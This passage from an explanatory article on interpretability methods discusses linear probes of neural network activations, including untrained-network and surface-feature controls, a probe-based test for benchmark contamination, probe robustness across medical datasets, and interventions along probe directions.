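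Hewitt and Liang also describe a 2018 study by Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman, who found nearly the same part-of-speech accuracy for trained and untrained networks. When they cut the number of the probe's training examples, accuracy was clearly higher for the trained networks. A smaller training set contains fewer of the words in the test set, so memorisation helps the probe less.

An untrained copy of the network is a fairer comparison than a model of a different size because it has the same width as the original. The difference in probe accuracy between the original and the copy measures what training added. This difference can be small even when the original encodes the property strongly, because a property that is already linearly separable in the input can be strongly encoded in both networks.

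### How much the activations add to surface features

A researcher who can name the likely confounds can measure how much separation remains after accounting for them. Let z be a list of surface features, such as sentence length and the number of punctuation marks. The remaining separation is Δ² for z and x together minus Δ² for z alone.

To see what this difference contains, predict each activation from z by least squares within the classes and subtract the prediction. If Σ_zz is the within-class covariance of the surface features and Σ_xz holds their within-class covariances with the activations, the remainder is

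r = x − Σ_xzΣ_zz⁻¹z.

Replacing (z, x) with (z, r) is an invertible linear map, so Δ² stays the same. And because r is uncorrelated with z within the classes, the squared separations add up:

Δ²(z, x) = Δ²(z) + d_rᵀΣ_r⁻¹d_r.

Here Σ_r is the within-class covariance of r, and d_r = d_x − Σ_xzΣ_zz⁻¹d_z is the part of the class difference in the activations that the class difference in z does not predict.

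Suppose length is the only surface feature. It has a within-class variance of 1, and positive sentences are one unit longer on average, so Δ²(z) = 1. A single activation also has a within-class variance of 1, and its within-class correlation with length is 0.8. How much the activation adds beyond length depends on the difference between its means in the two classes.

| Class difference in the activation | Δ² of the activation alone | Δ² of length and activation | Added by the activation |
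|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.11 |
| 1.6 | 2.56 | 2.78 | 1.78 |
| 0 | 0 | 2.78 | 1.78 |

In the first row, a probe on the activation would be 66% accurate under the normal model, but only because the activation varies with length. The added amount can also mislead, as in the last row, where the activation has no class difference and adds separation only by cancelling noise, like neuron 2 in the earlier two-neuron layer. Researchers should therefore report Δ² for the activations alone next to the added amount.

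Subtracting accuracies instead would make the result depend on how well the surface features already predict the property. When the activations add 1 to Δ², the oracle accuracy rises from 50% to 69% if the surface features alone give a Δ² of 0, but only from 93% to 94% if they give a Δ² of 9.

The estimate also needs the correction for dimension described earlier. With 400 balanced examples, three surface features with a true Δ² of 1, and 100 activations that add nothing, the uncorrected D² averages 1.0 for the surface features alone and 2.7 for the surface features and activations together, so the activations appear to add 1.7. For normally distributed data, correcting each estimate for its own number of features (3 and 103) removes this bias.

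The researcher has to judge which features belong in z. Length is an obvious candidate, but the number of words like "delicious" or "awful" is not, because reviewers use such words to express sentiment, and controlling for them would remove much of the property itself. The method accounts only for linear effects of the features in z, so the researcher may also want to include their squares and products.

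### When the control itself misleads

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) shows how easily probe results can be misread when testing for benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model's training data contain the questions later used to test it. The probe is trained to distinguish suspect questions from reference questions that the model has not seen. If it succeeds, the model may have memorised the suspect questions, or the two sets may simply differ as texts.

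A classifier with no access to the model's later layers gives a first indication of how much accuracy comes from other sources. Braun's version used character sequences, text lengths, averaged token embeddings and likelihoods from a separate language model. It reached a balanced accuracy of 86% on WikiMIA, a dataset whose "seen" and "unseen" passages come from different periods, so no probe result on that dataset can show memorisation by itself. On two parts of the Pile, where both sets came from the same sources, it scored between 49% and 52%, close to chance.

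The protocol also repeats the whole analysis with random labels, on random projections of the activations, and on samples matched for length. It runs the same analysis on two random halves of the reference set, which should show no difference. It uses activations from before the model receives the answer to the question, because later activations could reflect whether the model treats the answer as plausible, and contamination also affects that.

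Braun first considered subtracting the text classifier's accuracy from the probe's. In simulations without any memorisation, a test based on the largest difference across layers, with a nominal error rate of 5%, reported contamination 3% of the time when the text classifier had 96 features, 53% with 400 and 99% with 1,200. As with probes, adding features lowered the classifier's held-out accuracy, here from 65% to 57%, which made the probe look better by comparison. Using Δ² would not avoid this problem here, because the correction requires more examples than features and the simulated comparison had only 400 examples.

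Braun therefore tested how the probe's accuracy changes with depth, using layer weights that sum to zero so that the control's accuracy cancels. The test also subtracts the depth profile between two groups of reference questions chosen to differ in a surface feature. This kept the error rate near its nominal level in simulations, but the subtracted profile was very noisy on real models. In models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated with test questions, its standard deviation was 1.3 to 1.6 times that of the permutation test's null distribution. One of four comparisons had a p-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 when Braun included that noise. That comparison was also for the model that had seen the questions 7 times, and neither comparison for the model that had seen them 50 times was significant.

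None of the comparisons that met the protocol's conditions showed contamination. This is weak evidence that the models lack a direction for familiar text, because Braun had no calibration of how much exposure the method can detect on real models. It is better evidence that a control baseline adds its own bias and variance to the final number.

### Whether a direction survives a change of dataset

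A researcher can't list every surface feature a probe might use, but a probe that relies on features peculiar to one dataset should do worse on another. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tested this with 500 questions from MedQA, a dataset based on US medical licensing exams. They paired each question once with its correct answer and once with a wrong answer, and had a language model rewrite every pair in the style of a textbook, a patient, a clinical note and a casual online message. They trained penalised logistic probes on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to predict whether the answer was correct.

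The probes trained on the textbook versions of 400 questions had an average AUROC of 0.775 on the textbook versions of the other 100. A probe trained on shuffled labels averaged 0.488. The changes in style, specialty and dataset had very different effects.

| Change from the training data | Average fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Other medical specialties | 0.03 |
| Other writing styles | 0.095 |
| MMLU-medical, another exam dataset | 0.12 |
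| MedMCQA, Indian entrance exams | 0.21 |

Under the normal formulas, the drop on MedMCQA corresponds to a fall in separation along the probe's direction from about 1.1 to 0.2. Question format doesn't explain the drop, because AUROC stayed at 0.56 when Mishra and colleagues rewrote 100 MedMCQA questions in the style of MedQA. They suspect the cause is how the exam writers wrote the wrong answers, but they reached this view by eliminating other explanations and did not test it.

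When a probe scores lower on a new dataset, the classes there may be less separated, or they may be separated along a different direction. A probe trained on MedMCQA scored 0.607 on MedQA, where the original probe had reached 0.775. The classes in MedQA were therefore separated, but mostly not along the MedMCQA probe's direction. Some of this mismatch may come from estimation error.

The comparison between style and dataset is less clear than it looks in the table. For each style, Mishra and colleagues reported the layer with the highest AUROC on the test examples, but for the new datasets they kept the layer chosen on MedQA. Across three rules for choosing the layer, the drop in AUROC for style ranged from 0.080 to 0.160, and the largest drop is greater than the one on MMLU-medical.

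Mishra and colleagues also compared three kinds of probe at the same layer. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units gained only 0.037 AUROC on average over the logistic probe, so most of the signal they could extract was linear. When the style changed, a mean-difference probe lost 0.075 on average, slightly less than the logistic probe, and it was 0.070 better on clinical notes, the hardest style. They attribute this to the logistic probe's penalty, which they say made the probe fit the textbook style too closely. This seems unlikely, because a larger penalty moves a logistic probe towards the mean difference. With 800 training examples and thousands of activations, the penalty may have been too small, and trying several values would show whether it was.

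### Intervening along the probe's direction

A probe can pass all of these controls and still detect something that the network never uses. Researchers test for use by changing the activations and observing the output. The workshop paper *Pretty Linear Liars* (Vilhelmsson Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) reports this test for probes with and without a ridge penalty.

One experiment concerned birth years in Llama-2-7B. The model completed prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", and its next digit gave the decade. The probes predicted the person's true birth year, scaled to a variance of 1, from the 4,096 activations at the last token of the name in layer 8. To test a direction, the researchers replaced the component of one person's activations along that direction with another person's, then checked whether the predicted decade changed to the second person's.

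One study compared an unpenalised least-squares probe, a ridge probe, and distributed alignment search, which trains a direction on the outcomes of interventions on the representation.

| Direction | Error in fitting the birth year | Error in the decade after intervention | Variance along the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | – | 13.7 | – |
| Unpenalised probe | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 |
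| Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| Trained on interventions | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 |

The unpenalised probe had the lowest fitting error, but its direction had no effect on the output. The ridge probe's direction worked almost as well as the one trained to change the output. The ridge direction was 26° from that trained direction, and the unpenalised direction was 85° from it.

The fitting errors in the table come from the 8,000 prompts used for training. When a fifth of the prompts were held out in a separate check, the unpenalised probe's error rose from 0.05 on the training prompts to 0.38 on new ones, while the ridge probe's error rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. Least-squares theory accounts well for the unpenalised probe's errors. If the best linear probe has an error of σ², an unpenalised probe has an error of about σ²(1−γ) on its training data and σ²/(1−γ) on new data. With 6,400 training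 prompts, γ is 0.64, and both errors imply a σ² of about 0.14. For training on all 8,000 prompts, the same σ² predicts an error of 0.07, which matches the table. A linear probe with unlimited data would therefore predict birth years better than the ridge probe did, and much of the unpenalised probe's weight vector was estimation noise.

In the paper's other experiment, a small transformer had learned to predict the output of a random process with three hidden states, and the probes estimated the probability of each state. The researchers used every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so there was no sampling error to explain the results. The unpenalised probe again had the lower fitting error, about a fortieth of the ridge probe's, and intervening along it again had almost no effect. It was also more accurate than the ridge probe on held-out sequences. More than 90% of its squared weight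 lay on one direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, which is so small that it could be rounding error.

These results show that an accurate probe's weight vector can be a poor direction for changing a network's output, but not that the network ignores the property. The weights are a filter for reading out the property, not the pattern it produces in the activations, so they can point in a direction with almost no variance. Swapping the component along such a direction barely changes the activations. A ridge penalty moves the direction towards the pattern, which may partly explain why the ridge probes worked better. It isn't a full explanation, because in Llama the intervention error rose again when the penalty became very large.

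The study has other limits. Its targets were continuous, whereas most probes predict classes, and it tested only one large language model. Apart from the two held-out checks, the researchers fitted and evaluated the probes on the same data. They chose the ridge penalty that gave the best intervention results, so the 7.1 shows what a ridge probe can achieve with the help of causal data. Tuning the penalty on prediction error alone might have produced a different direction.

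### Is availability worth measuring?

Decodability may be irrelevant unless the network uses the property. The planted arithmetic errors described earlier support this view, since the probes that detected them could hardly predict the final answer. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution. Bertram and colleagues trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, some with an extra loss that made neurons specialise in particular digits. The two kinds of network had the same linear CKA with ordinary networks, 0.976, and similar accuracy, but their neurons were organised differently. On heavily blurred images, the specialised networks were 28% accurate and the others 32%. Bertram and colleagues conclude that such measures are still informative about what can be read out of a population of neurons but don't determine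 how the population works.

Availability, which Δ measures, can still be useful to know on its own. For example, someone who wants to flag wrong medical answers from a model's activations needs a signal that is available and stable, whether or not the model uses it. A probe isn't necessarily the best tool for this, though. Mishra and colleagues asked models whether an answer was correct, and in the two larger models, the probability assigned to "yes" was about as informative as the probe. Measurements across layers can also show where a property becomes linearly separable, even if no later layer depends on it.

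Without an intervention, probe accuracy cannot support the claim that a model answers correctly because it encodes a property, since that claim is about whether the model uses the property. If changing the activations along the probe's direction does not change the model's answers, the model may still use the property through a different direction or a nonlinear function of the activations.

Lee and colleagues describe work by Park and others that distinguishes the hypothesis that a linear probe can measure a concept from the hypothesis that adding a vector can change it. Park and colleagues show that a suitable choice of inner product unifies the two, but their proof covers only the final layer, just before the model computes word probabilities. There is no such guarantee for the earlier layers, where researchers do most of their probing.
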